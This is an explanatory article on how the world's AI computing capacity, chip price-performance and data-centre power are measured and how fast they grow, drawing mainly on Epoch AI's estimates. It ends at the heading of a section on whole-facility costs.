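# How AI computing capacity, cost and efficiency grow, and how well growth models predict them

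## Units, quantities and the arithmetic of growth

AI computing capacity is the amount of arithmetic that the world's specialised AI processors can do per second. Developers use it to train models (run the long calculations by which models learn from data), to run experiments, and to serve finished models to users (inference). Capacity grows as companies buy chips, build data centres to hold them and find the electricity to run them. Forecasts of it therefore matter to people who plan power grids and chip factories as well as to AI researchers.

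Most of the public figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates them from company accounts, permits, press reports and satellite images, because chip companies do not consistently publish what they sell. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments since 2022, the upper end of most 90% confidence intervals is about twice the lower end, so a difference of 10 or 20% between two estimates means little.

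### Chips, racks and data centres

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to do many simple calculations at once. The main examples are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units, after the video-game chips they descend from) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). The unit of speed is FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, where an operation is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. Training a recent leading model takes around 10^26 of these operations. Ostrovsky (2026) calculates in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that if everyone on Earth did one operation per second, the job would take about 400 million years. A hundred thousand Nvidia H100 chips running at their rated speed would need about six days.

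Operators mount accelerators in servers and stack the servers in racks, metal cabinets a little over two metres tall. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs and draws over 100 kilowatts, while a rack in an ordinary data centre commonly draws about 10. An AI data centre is one or more buildings full of such racks. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers*, a database of the largest sites, counts neighbouring buildings as one data centre if they share a hardware owner or an operator and are within roughly 10 km of each other.

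Watts measure the rate at which equipment uses electricity. One AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven, so a million chips draw a gigawatt, not counting cooling, networking or other equipment. Published power figures vary in how much of this other equipment they include. Epoch AI calculated the differences for data centres built around Nvidia's GB200 systems. At peak, the servers draw 1.53 times as much as the AI chips inside them, since they also contain ordinary processors and other parts. The total for all computing equipment, called IT power, is 1.14 times what the servers draw. The whole facility, with its cooling, lighting and electrical losses, draws about 1.4 times the IT power. A 1,000-watt chip therefore needs about 2,440 watts of facility power, and the AI chips account for about 41% of the total. A gigawatt of facility power supports nearly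 30% less computing than a gigawatt of IT power. Both are maximum figures, and average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

### H100-equivalents, and what they leave out

Chips differ too much in speed for a plain count to be useful. Capacity is therefore usually expressed in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would provide the same computing speed. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic (on numbers that occupy eight binary digits) divided by the H100's, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres puts at 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second. Nvidia's data sheet lists twice that speed because its figure is based on sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation and that most real work cannot use. Using a newer chip's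 headline speed without halving it will double that chip's apparent capacity.

Estimates of computing capacity differ greatly depending on whether they count chips or H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Google received about 416,000 TPU v5e chips in the first quarter of 2024, or 83,000 H100-equivalents. Google's later TPUv7 counts as 2.3 H100s, and Nvidia's B200 as about 2.5.

Measuring chip performance at 8 bits is a convention. The choice of precision usually has little effect on comparisons between chips, because they tend to run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long. But it matters for some chips, such as Nvidia's GB300, which equals 2.5 H100s at 8 bits. Some of Epoch AI's price statistics instead use operations per second multiplied by the number of bits, and by that measure the GB300 equals nearly four H100s.

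All of these are peak speeds from specifications. A chip's achieved performance, its speed on an actual job, is lower because the chip often has to wait for data from its memory or from other chips. The gap depends on the software, the model's design, the network's layout and the kind of work. The ratio of achieved to peak performance also changes over time, so growth in peak capacity can misstate growth in useful output. Jason Li, in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, found that the capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year in which peak 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold.

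The number of chips sold also differs from the number running. Epoch AI's sales figures cover chips that are ready for installation, whether or not anyone has switched them on. For its data-centre estimates, Epoch AI assumes a lag of one quarter between sale and deployment. If cumulative sales triple in a year, that lag leaves the running total about 24% below the sold total. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales puts the typical lifespan of a chip at three to six years and makes no deduction for retired chips. A chart of "total AI capacity" therefore normally shows the combined peak speed of all chips sold to date.

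### Doubling time, stock and flow

Growth this fast is easier to grasp as a doubling time. If a quantity multiplies by a factor g every year, then after T years it has multiplied by g^T. Setting g^T equal to 2 and solving gives

T = ln 2 / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm and T is in years. Growth of 3.3-fold a year, Epoch AI's estimate for the period since 2022, gives 0.693 / 1.194 = 0.58 years, or 7 months. Growth of 2.5-fold, Epoch AI's later estimate for the period since 2024, gives 0.693 / 0.916 = 0.76 years, or 9 months. Two months may not sound like much. Over five years, though, the faster rate multiplies capacity by about 390 and the slower one by about 98.

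The formula can also be used to check published numbers. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that leading chips become roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year and double in efficiency every 2.7 years. These figures are inconsistent, because efficiency that grows 40% a year doubles in 2.1 years, while a doubling time of 2.7 years corresponds to annual growth of 29%.

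A growth rate also has to be defined as the growth of either a stock (all the capacity that exists at a date) or a flow (the capacity added during a period). People often confuse the two. Epoch AI presented its 3.3-fold rate as growth in total available capacity but fitted it to quarterly sales, which are a flow. The confusion doesn't matter if growth holds steady for years, because a flow that triples every year eventually produces a stock that triples every year. When growth speeds up or slows down, the stock and the flow grow at different rates.

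A hypothetical country starts with 20 units of capacity. Its yearly additions triple at first, then grow by only 50% a year from Year 3 on.

| Year | Capacity added | Growth of additions | Stock at year's end | Growth of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | – | 60 | 3.0× |
| 2 | 120 | 3.0× | 180 | 3.0× |
| 3 | 180 | 1.5× | 360 | 2.0× |
| 4 | 270 | 1.5× | 630 | 1.75× |
| 5 | 405 | 1.5× | 1,035 | 1.64× |

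In Year 3 the doubling time of the additions jumps from under 8 months to more than 20. The stock still doubles that year, and two years later it is still growing faster than the additions, because even slower-growing additions are large relative to the existing stock. Someone who tracked only the stock would see a gradual slowdown, even though growth in chip production had slowed abruptly. Additions can also be misleading, because sales bunch around the launch of each new chip generation and one weak quarter may just be a pause between products.

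Growth in the total stock and growth in yearly installations can also differ in real data, though by less. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, while the capacity installed that year was 2.7 times the previous year's.

The table also shows that ignoring retirements causes only a small error for now. If by Year 5 the country had scrapped everything it owned at the end of Year 1, it would lose 60 of its 1,035 units, or 6%. The error grows as growth slows, because old chips then make up a larger share of the total.

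### Two identities and a bottleneck

Two equations connect capacity to the things people pay for. The one for money is

new capacity = spending × price-performance

where price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys, after inflation. Epoch AI measures it by adding up the peak performance of all the chips sold in a quarter and dividing by what buyers paid for them. In the last quarter of 2025, for instance, buyers spent about $15.5 billion on Nvidia's GB200. At $26,000 each, that money would have bought some 597,000 H100s. A dollar spent on GB200s bought 1.76 times as much performance, so the purchase added about 1.05 million H100-equivalents. Spending here means spending on chips alone. Servers, networks and buildings cost a great deal more, and dividing a company's whole construction budget by the price of a chip overstates what it will get.

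For electricity the equation is

capacity = power × energy efficiency

with energy efficiency as computing speed per watt. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 megawatts of IT power and holds 818,000 H100-equivalents, in Epoch AI's estimate. Colossus 2, which SpaceXAI owns in Memphis, has less power, 946 megawatts, but more computing: 1,112,000 H100-equivalents. The difference lies in the hardware. Colossus 2 gets about 1,175 H100-equivalents out of each megawatt and New Carlisle about 790. "The largest data centre in the world" is thus a different place depending on the unit.

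In both equations the growth factors multiply, so any two of them determine the third. If a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing each year, spending has to grow 1.67-fold a year for new capacity to grow 2.5-fold. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing capacity grew around fourfold a year. This implies that efficiency improved by about a third annually.

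The equations hold by definition, so they split growth into parts without explaining any of them. The parts can also affect each other. For example, a rush of spending may raise chip prices and so lower price-performance. The money equation gives a flow, while the power equation, applied to all the power in use, gives a stock. Comparing them for a single year requires counting only the power that came online in that year.

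With that adjustment the two fit into one rule. Running a chip takes the chip itself, a building, electricity and the money to pay for everything, and a surplus of one does not make up for a lack of another. So

capacity = the smallest of what chips, buildings, power and money each allow.

Suppose a company can afford 300,000 H100-equivalents, has confirmed orders for 250,000, is finishing halls with room for 400,000, and has a grid connection that can run 200,000. It will run only 200,000 because electricity is the bottleneck, and spending another billion dollars on chips would only add to the number sitting unused. If the utility then enlarges the connection to serve 350,000, capacity rises only to 250,000, because chips have become the bottleneck. Chip supply has bottlenecks of its own. According to Epoch AI, production needs processors, fast memory and factory equipment from different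 companies, and grows only as fast as the slowest of them.

The rule is strictest over months. Over a few years, companies can trade one input for another, for example by installing gas turbines on site instead of waiting for a grid connection, or by choosing chips that do more per watt. The four limits then start to move together, and the bottleneck at one date may not be the bottleneck at the next.

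Several kinds of model turn these quantities into forecasts. Trend extrapolation assumes that a past growth rate continues. In a learning curve, also known as Wright's law, unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. An S-curve starts out nearly exponential, slows, and levels off at a ceiling. Tipping-point models are used to look for a threshold beyond which adoption sustains itself and becomes hard to reverse. Supply-limit models apply the bottleneck rule to future years by estimating how much capacity each input will allow and taking the smallest estimate.

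## How much AI computing capacity exists and how fast it grows

All of these models need a record of past capacity. Epoch AI reconstructs one, mostly from what chip sellers report to their shareholders.

### From revenue to chips

Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity. The company reports its revenue from AI computing equipment every quarter. This revenue came to $38.9 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2024 and $102.3 billion in the next. To convert it into computing capacity, Epoch AI first subtracts the 1–5% that it attributes to software and cloud services. It splits the rest among chip models, based on what Nvidia's executives tell investors about which products are selling. It then divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price to get the number of chips, and multiplies that number by the chip's rating to get H100-equivalents.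 Finally, it adjusts the results from Nvidia's fiscal quarters to calendar quarters.

In the quarter that ended in January 2025, for example, Nvidia earned about $11 billion from its new Blackwell generation (the B200 and related chips). Epoch AI puts the average price between $33,000 and $42,000. At $37,000 per chip, that revenue corresponds to 297,000 chips, or about 750,000 H100-equivalents. The estimate falls to 660,000 H100-equivalents at the highest price and rises to 840,000 at the lowest. About two thirds of that fiscal quarter fell in 2024, so some 200,000 of the chips belong to the last quarter of 2024, which is close to the 201,000 in Epoch AI's database.

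Epoch AI estimates Google's spending on TPUs from the revenue of Broadcom, because Google designs the chips but buys them through Broadcom, which does the physical design and orders the manufacturing. Broadcom's revenue from AI semiconductors was $12.2 billion in its 2024 fiscal year, and about two thirds of that came from custom accelerators. Epoch AI subtracts the spending of Meta, the other large customer, and estimates that Google spent $7–7.5 billion. TPUs have no list price, so Epoch AI adds up the cost of the parts and assumes that Broadcom keeps a gross margin of around 60%. By this estimate, a TPU v7 costs Broadcom about $5,000 to make and Google about $12,000 to buy.

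There is less evidence for other companies. Amazon has disclosed one cumulative figure for its Trainium2 chip. For Huawei, Epoch AI combines outside analysts' estimates, which for 2025 range from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis). Epoch AI leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's in-house chips and the accelerators made by Intel and several start-ups, which it believes add up to less than 10% of the world's stock.

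Errors in Epoch AI's chip counts come mainly from its estimates of prices and product mix. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to those chips, which would mean 5 million chips at that price. It used somewhat higher prices and estimated 4.3 million. For Blackwell, it estimated 2.54 million chips, while Huang claimed 3 million. Its largest error was for Amazon's Trainium2, which it first estimated at 2.5 million chips using satellite images and analysts' guesses. A month later, Amazon put the number at 1.4 million.

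These errors nearly cancel in the total, since the missing Blackwells come to roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents and the surplus Hoppers and Trainiums to about 1 million, but the method doesn't guarantee this. Errors can also affect the total and its growth rate differently. A price that is 20% too high in every quarter makes the total too low but doesn't change its growth rate, while a wrong guess about when buyers moved from one chip generation to the next distorts growth even if the total is right.

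### The total

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put cumulative AI chip sales at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts at full load, about twice New York City's average consumption. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* reported that Stanford University's AI Index gave 17.1 million for early 2026. By June, Epoch AI was using a figure of 20.2 million for all chips sold through the end of 2025.

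These three numbers describe nearly the same moment, so the one-third increase across them does not represent five months of growth. The January data covered Nvidia's sales through 26 October 2025 and Google's through 2 November, the ends of the latest fiscal quarters. If both companies kept selling at October's pace, the missing weeks would add about 2.4 million H100-equivalents. Corrections like the one for Trainium2 also changed the figure.

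There is no published total for mid-2026, but it can be estimated. Epoch AI's figure of 2.6-fold growth covers the year from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, according to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The quarterly sales in the January database add up to 12.6 million H100-equivalents by mid-2025, and multiplying by 2.6 gives about 33 million. This estimate is subject to every error described above, but it is consistent with 20.2 million at the end of 2025 and two further quarters of rising sales.

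### From seven months to nine

Epoch AI's first growth estimate, from January 2026, was 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% confidence interval 2.7-fold to 4.1-fold), a doubling time of 7 months. It came from a log-linear regression, which fits a straight line to the logarithm of each quarter's sales over time. The slope of the line gives the growth rate, which the method treats as constant.

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, October 2026) splits the growth into two periods instead of fitting a single trend line. Quarterly additions to capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 had just set off a rush for computing capacity and Nvidia was selling its new H100 chip. Since 2024, quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year.

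The new rate lies below the entire old interval. This is possible because the interval only measured uncertainty about the slope on the assumption that growth was constant, and the older data already showed that it was not. Nvidia and Google together sold 91,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022, 534,000 in the last quarter of 2023 (a 5.9-fold increase) and 1.52 million in the last quarter of 2024 (a 2.9-fold increase). For all the companies in the database, sales rose from 0.92 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.89 million in the third quarter of 2025, or 2.6-fold a year. A line through the whole period averages the 2023 surge with the slower growth before and after it, and there is no reason to expect that average to continue.

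A gap in the records probably raised the first estimate too. The database has Nvidia's sales from 2022 and Google's from late that year, but those of AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024. Epoch AI judged the effect minimal because these three companies accounted for less than 10% of the total by early 2024. But the regression used quarterly sales, and the three companies made up about 25% of those in the first quarter of 2024, so some of the recorded growth that year came from adding them to the database.

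Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but it is not statistically significant. With only about ten quarters of data, steady growth could look like a slowdown by chance. Product cycles also make the trend harder to judge, because one quarter at one company can noticeably shift a trend this short. Nvidia has begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had recorded no revenue from it by the end of its July quarter. Meanwhile, Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in a single quarter, to 2 million H100-equivalents, because it sold about 65% more chips and the chips were more powerful.

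The revision also shifts forecast dates. In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues reported that the world's data centres held about 20 million AI chips, a number doubling every nine months and on pace to reach 200 million by the end of 2028. Growing tenfold takes 3.3 doublings, or 30 months at that rate. At the earlier, faster rate it would take 23 months, and the total would reach 200 million in the first half of 2028. The projection also applies the growth rate of new sales to the total stock of chips. This makes little difference for now, because the stock grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, close to the 2.5-fold growth of additions.

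### The largest sites

The world's AI computing capacity can grow because companies build more data centres or because they build bigger ones. Epoch AI tracks the growth in size through the record for the most computing capacity at a single site. The projections in this table date from June 2026.

| Date | Site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Papillion (Google) | 80,000 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (SpaceXAI) | 100,000 |
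| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| February 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 490,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | 760,000 |
| *June 2026, projected* | New Carlisle | 820,000 |
| *July 2026, projected* | Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,100,000 |
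| *October 2027, projected* | Goodnight (Google) | 2,000,000 |
| *November 2027, projected* | QTS Cedar Rapids | 3,500,000 |
| *January 2028, projected* | Hyperion (Meta) | 3,700,000 |

The record has doubled every 7 months since August 2024, which is again 3.3-fold a year, though it matches the old worldwide figure only by coincidence. The growth rate is uncertain because it depends on a handful of estimates, each of which could be off by 30% in capacity and three months in date. When Epoch AI randomly varied the data within such margins a thousand times, the growth rate mostly fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year.

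New Carlisle and Colossus 2 have since reached the sizes projected for the summer of 2026, but Epoch AI found no site that would clearly exceed Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027. By September 2027 the fitted line would be near 4 million H100-equivalents, while the largest site would still have 1.1 million. Epoch AI describes the completion of Cedar Rapids and Hyperion as a return to the trend, and both would fall within its 90% prediction range. But Hyperion's 3.7 million would still be about 30% below the line, and growth from July 2026 to January 2028 would be only about 2.2-fold a year. Construction schedules slip more often than they speed up, so the true figure could well be lower. Because the record rises only when a larger site is completed, a smooth curve is a poor guide to the size of the largest site in any particular month.

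### Why the growth rates differ

Other published series track groups of machines or single companies. An AI supercomputer is a large cluster of AI chips that can work on one job. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on over 500 of them from 2019 to 2025 and found that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months, or grew 2.5-fold a year. More chips and better chips contributed equally to the growth. In *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, Heffernan puts each contribution at 1.6-fold a year, which together make 2.56-fold.

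OpenAI is one of the few developers that have published their own capacity figures for several years. Its data-centre capacity was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 at the end of 2025.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold per quarter, single fit | 3.3× | 2022–2025 |
| AI chips sold per quarter, surge | about 6× | 2023 |
| AI chips sold per quarter, recent | about 2.5× | since 2024 |
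| All AI chips sold to date | 2.6× | mid-2025 to mid-2026 |
| All Nvidia chips in existence | 2.3× | since 2019 |
| Largest data centre | 3.3× | since August 2024 |
| Leading AI supercomputers | 2.5× | 2019–2025 |
| OpenAI's data-centre power | about 3× | 2024–2025 |
| OpenAI's computing capacity | about 4× | 2024–2025 |

These numbers measure different things, so it would be a mistake to average them or to pick the one with the best data. Part of the spread comes from the periods they cover. The two series that go back to 2019 include several years before the boom and have some of the lowest growth rates in the table. The numbers also differ in units. The supercomputer study measures 16-bit arithmetic, and its growth rate would be different for 8-bit arithmetic if chipmakers improved the two at different speeds.

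Concentration explains more, because the largest site's capacity can grow faster than the world total for as long as companies put a growing share of their chips in one place. Colossus 1 held about 2% of all the AI computing capacity ever sold when it opened with 100,000 chips in September 2024. Colossus 2 held a little over 3% of the mid-2026 total. A rise of one or two percentage points in a single site's share is enough for the largest site's capacity to grow 3.3-fold while the world total grows less than 3-fold. OpenAI's fleet has also grown faster than the world total because OpenAI has been taking a larger share of the supply.

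The series also differ in what they count, since world figures cover chips sold, while site and company figures cover facilities in operation. In the spring of 2026, Epoch AI's data-centre records included 5.2 million operating H100-equivalents, compared with the 20.2 million sold through 2025. Most of the difference is computing capacity in data centres too small or obscure for Epoch AI to have found. The site database is therefore useful for following the biggest projects but a poor basis for a world total.

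Heffernan cites an Epoch AI estimate that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, faster than nearly everything in the table. Developers achieved this partly by making training runs longer, by about 1.5-fold a year since 2018. Runs cannot keep getting longer forever. Because longer runs use more computing without needing more chips, the training figures don't show that hardware itself grew fivefold a year.

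### Where the chips are

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

In November 2026, Ben Cottier of Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in the United States, or some 78,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than Colossus 1 had when it opened two years earlier. Comparing these sites exaggerates the national gap, because Colossus 2 is about 14 times the size of Horinger, while the United States has received about seven times as much computing capacity as China. Horinger may not be China's largest site, since Epoch AI's database lists an Alibaba data centre at Zhangbei with 130,000 H100-equivalents.

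Chip counts overstate China's computing capacity. Nvidia sold about 1.5 million H20s there from early 2024 until US export controls stopped the sales in 2025. It had slowed the chip down to comply with earlier controls, and each H20 is equivalent to about 0.15 of an H100, so these sales added about 220,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei, whose newer chips are more powerful, added 530,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, about 5% of that year's world sales.

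The chips in a country also differ from the chips its companies use. Pilz and colleagues note that many AI supercomputers are available remotely, so a Chinese company can rent capacity abroad. Smuggling adds an unknown number of chips. Epoch AI found a mismatch between Chinese and Malaysian trade statistics that is consistent with more than $3 billion of chips having reached China through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025. At $30,000 each, $3 billion would buy 100,000 H100s, which is more than Horinger's total capacity.

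### How much of it the leading labs use

The companies that build the most advanced AI models together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI concludes this for the five developers with the most capacity, although only rough estimates exist for most of them. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts, which Epoch AI converts to around 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 8% of all AI chips sold through 2025. Since chips take about three months to go into service, OpenAI's share of the capacity in operation was nearer 10%. The capacity that the five developers don't use serves cloud customers, recommendation and advertising systems, smaller developers, governments and universities.

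A lab that starts with a tenth of the world's capacity can grow faster than the world for a while. If its capacity kept growing fourfold a year while the world's grew 2.6-fold, its share would rise by about half each year and pass 100% in a little over five years. Even before then, the lab would need more new chips than the world adds. Its share of the chips added worldwide would have to be 19% in the first year, 44% in the third, 68% in the fourth and 105% in the fifth.

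The leading labs as a group would reach the limit much sooner, because they start from a larger share. If five labs held 40% of the world's capacity and all grew fourfold each year, they would need three quarters of the chips added in the first year and more than all of them in the second. Their growth would have to slow unless world capacity grew faster. Epoch AI considers faster world growth unlikely without dramatic economic changes, given that companies already spend close to $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure.

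Labs can put off the limit by taking over chips that others bought. Anthropic, for example, now uses Colossus 1, which SpaceXAI built for its own models. Such a deal raises one lab's capacity without adding to the world's. The labs' fourfold growth of recent years therefore can't be extrapolated in the same way as the world total, because it depends on a share of world capacity that has an upper bound. A lab that reaches that bound can grow only as fast as chip production allows.

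## How much computing a dollar buys

In 2025, the increase in computing per dollar contributed at least as much to the growth of new computing capacity as higher spending did.

### The average dollar

Epoch AI measures price-performance across 24 AI chips. For each quarter, it calculates

price-performance = sum of (speed × units sold) / sum of (price × units sold)

where both sums run over all the chips. Speed is peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, and prices are in constant 2025 dollars. The formula weights each chip by the money spent on it, so a bargain that few companies buy barely moves the average. In the last quarter of 2025, for example, Google's TPU v6e provided 5.9 times as much computing per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000. But it accounted for less than 3% of spending, and the average across all chips was only 2.3 times the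 H100's.

By this measure, a dollar bought about 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10^12 at the end of 2025. The exponential curve that best fits the twelve quarters rises 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. The actual path differed greatly from this smooth curve. The table below adds up Epoch AI's figures for individual chips, with the H100 at its 2025 price set to 1.

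| Quarter | Chip spending (billion 2025 dollars) | Blackwell's share of spending | Computing per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 3.8 | 0% | 0.92 |
| 2023 Q4 | 15.5 | 0% | 0.89 |
| 2024 Q2 | 26.9 | 0% | 0.98 |
| 2024 Q4 | 38.5 | 20% | 1.29 |
| 2025 Q1 | 42.0 | 47% | 1.60 |
| 2025 Q2 | 42.9 | 60% | 1.96 |
| 2025 Q3 | 50.9 | 72% | 2.27 |
| 2025 Q4 | 60.1 | 79% | 2.32 |

Price-performance grew only 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled in a year. Before mid-2024, most of the money went to the H100 and the similar H200, whose estimated price fell only from $30,000 in 2023 to $28,000 in 2024. The large gains came when buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A dollar bought about 1.75 times as much computing on the GB200 as on the H100, and about 2.3 times as much on the later GB300. Once Blackwell accounted for most of the spending, further switching to it could raise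 the average only slightly, and the average grew just 2.5% in the last quarter of 2025.

A forecaster extrapolating from the data up to mid-2024 would have expected almost no progress, while one using only the following year would have expected a doubling every year. The 49% rate is useful over periods long enough to include several chip generations, but is a poor guide to any single year.

Nvidia's next generation of GPUs, Rubin, may not increase the computing a dollar buys. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* reports analysts' estimates that a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs costs $7.8 million (Morgan Stanley) or $9.1 million (Bernstein), partly because memory has become so expensive. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) cites an estimate of $3.2–3.5 million for a GB200 rack with the same number of GPUs. At those prices, a Rubin rack has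 to be 2.2 to 2.8 times as fast as a GB200 rack to match its computing per dollar.

### Why older studies found slower progress

An earlier Epoch AI study of 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021 found that price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, or grew 33% a year. For the 26 of these models that AI researchers commonly used, it doubled every 2.07 years, or grew 40% a year.

The older study includes gaming cards, while the new one covers only chips built for AI. The older study also counts each chip model once, regardless of how many people bought it, so it measures how quickly the products on offer improved. The spending-weighted average reflects what companies bought, and it can stay flat for a year or more while buyers wait for a new generation.

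The number format also affects the estimate. The older study used 32-bit arithmetic throughout, while the new one rates a chip higher if it is especially fast with short numbers, as the GB300 is with 4-bit ones. At 8 bits, the GB300 is no faster than the GB200. If the GB300 is rated by its 8-bit speed instead, the curve fitted to the same twelve quarters rises about 40% a year and doubles in 2.1 years, almost exactly the older result for AI GPUs. The GB300's 4-bit speed can therefore account for the whole difference between the two estimates. Only developers whose models work well with 4-bit numbers can use that extra speed.

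The uncertainty ranges also overlap, at 1.4 to 2.3 years for the new doubling time and 1.5 to 3.1 years (a 95% interval) for the older one for AI GPUs. The figures in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* point to somewhat slower progress. The leading systems' 16-bit performance grew 2.5-fold a year and their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold. Performance per dollar therefore grew about 1.3-fold a year, which means it doubled roughly every two and a half years.

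The 49% rate also holds over a longer period that began before the recent boom. According to Epoch AI, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did at its launch in 2016 and provides roughly 200 times the performance. That makes it 37 times as cost-effective, a gain of 49% a year over nine years. A reasonable estimate of long-run growth is therefore 30–40% a year when the number format stays fixed, and closer to 50% when shorter formats count as progress.

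### Splitting the growth of 2025

The same data show how much of the growth in new capacity came from spending. Buyers spent about $120 billion on AI chips in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, an increase of 1.63-fold. The average dollar bought 1.91 times as much computing in 2025 as in 2024. Multiplying the two gives

1.63 × 1.91 = 3.1

so companies bought about 3.1 times as much new computing capacity in 2025 as in the year before.

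Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a lower figure, 2.7-fold, for the growth in newly installed capacity. That estimate is in H100-equivalents, which compare chips by their performance at 8 bits. The choice of 8 bits matters because buyers spent $65 billion in 2025, a third of the total, on the GB300, the newer of two Blackwell chips. In Epoch AI's chip data, the standalone version of each chip counts as 2.53 H100s, but the newer one costs $43,000 and the older one $37,000. By that measure, the newer chip provides 14% less computing per dollar.

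If the GB300 is rated at 8 bits, price-performance improved 1.67-fold in 2025 instead of 1.91-fold, and new capacity grew 2.7-fold. The number format alone is enough to explain the gap between the two estimates. Their exact agreement after this change may be partly luck, because they also differ in their dates and in whether they count chips as sold or as installed.

Either way, 2025 was a good year for price-performance. If spending keeps growing 1.63-fold a year and price-performance returns to its average growth of 40–49%, new capacity will grow 2.3- to 2.4-fold a year, slightly below the recent trend of 2.5-fold. If price-performance grew only 6%, as it did in the year before mid-2024, spending would have to grow 2.4-fold to keep new capacity growing 2.5-fold a year. Measuring the improvement in price-performance against cumulative production instead of time gives a learning rate.

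### What chips cost to make

Buyers pay several times what a chip costs to produce. Nvidia's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce and has a reported selling price of $30,000 to $40,000, which implies a gross margin of around 80%, according to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia B100, B200, GB200* put the margin on the previous generation's H100 above 85%.

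These margins overstate Nvidia's profit because Epoch AI's model leaves research and software out of the production cost. Nvidia also sells most Blackwell chips as part of larger systems, probably at lower margins. You et al. estimate a margin of about 75% for the company as a whole.

The industry's totals also show the gap between cost and price. Epoch AI estimates that the components of all the AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon cost about $53 billion in 2025. That is about 29% of what buyers paid for those chips, after subtracting around $15 billion for Huawei's chips from the $196 billion total.

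Price-performance can therefore change a great deal without any change in the chips. If Nvidia accepted the margin of about 60% that Broadcom is thought to earn on Google's TPUs, the price of a B200 would fall from $37,000 to $16,000, and a dollar would buy 2.3 times as much computing. That gain equals about two years of progress at the average rate, but it could happen only once. Forecasters who extend the past trend implicitly assume that margins will stay roughly where they are.

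Margins also distort comparisons between companies. Epoch AI prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, which You and colleagues estimate at about $4,100 for Google's TPU v6e and $4,000 for Amazon's Trainium2. On that basis, the Trainium2 provides nearly twice as much computing per dollar as the GB300, and the v6e about two and a half times as much. An outside customer would see a smaller advantage, because Google and Amazon add margins when they rent the chips out. Google and Broadcom have also begun selling TPUs to other companies. If those sales enter the data at higher prices, TPUs will appear to provide less computing per dollar even though the hardware is the same.

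Newer chips don't always provide more peak speed per dollar. At about $12,000, the TPU v7 gives Google 14% less computing per dollar than the v6e. The v7 has much more memory than the v6e, and the GB300 has more than the GB200. Buyers pay for the extra memory because it can make a chip faster in practice, but peak speed per dollar reflects only its cost.

### From the chip to the whole facility

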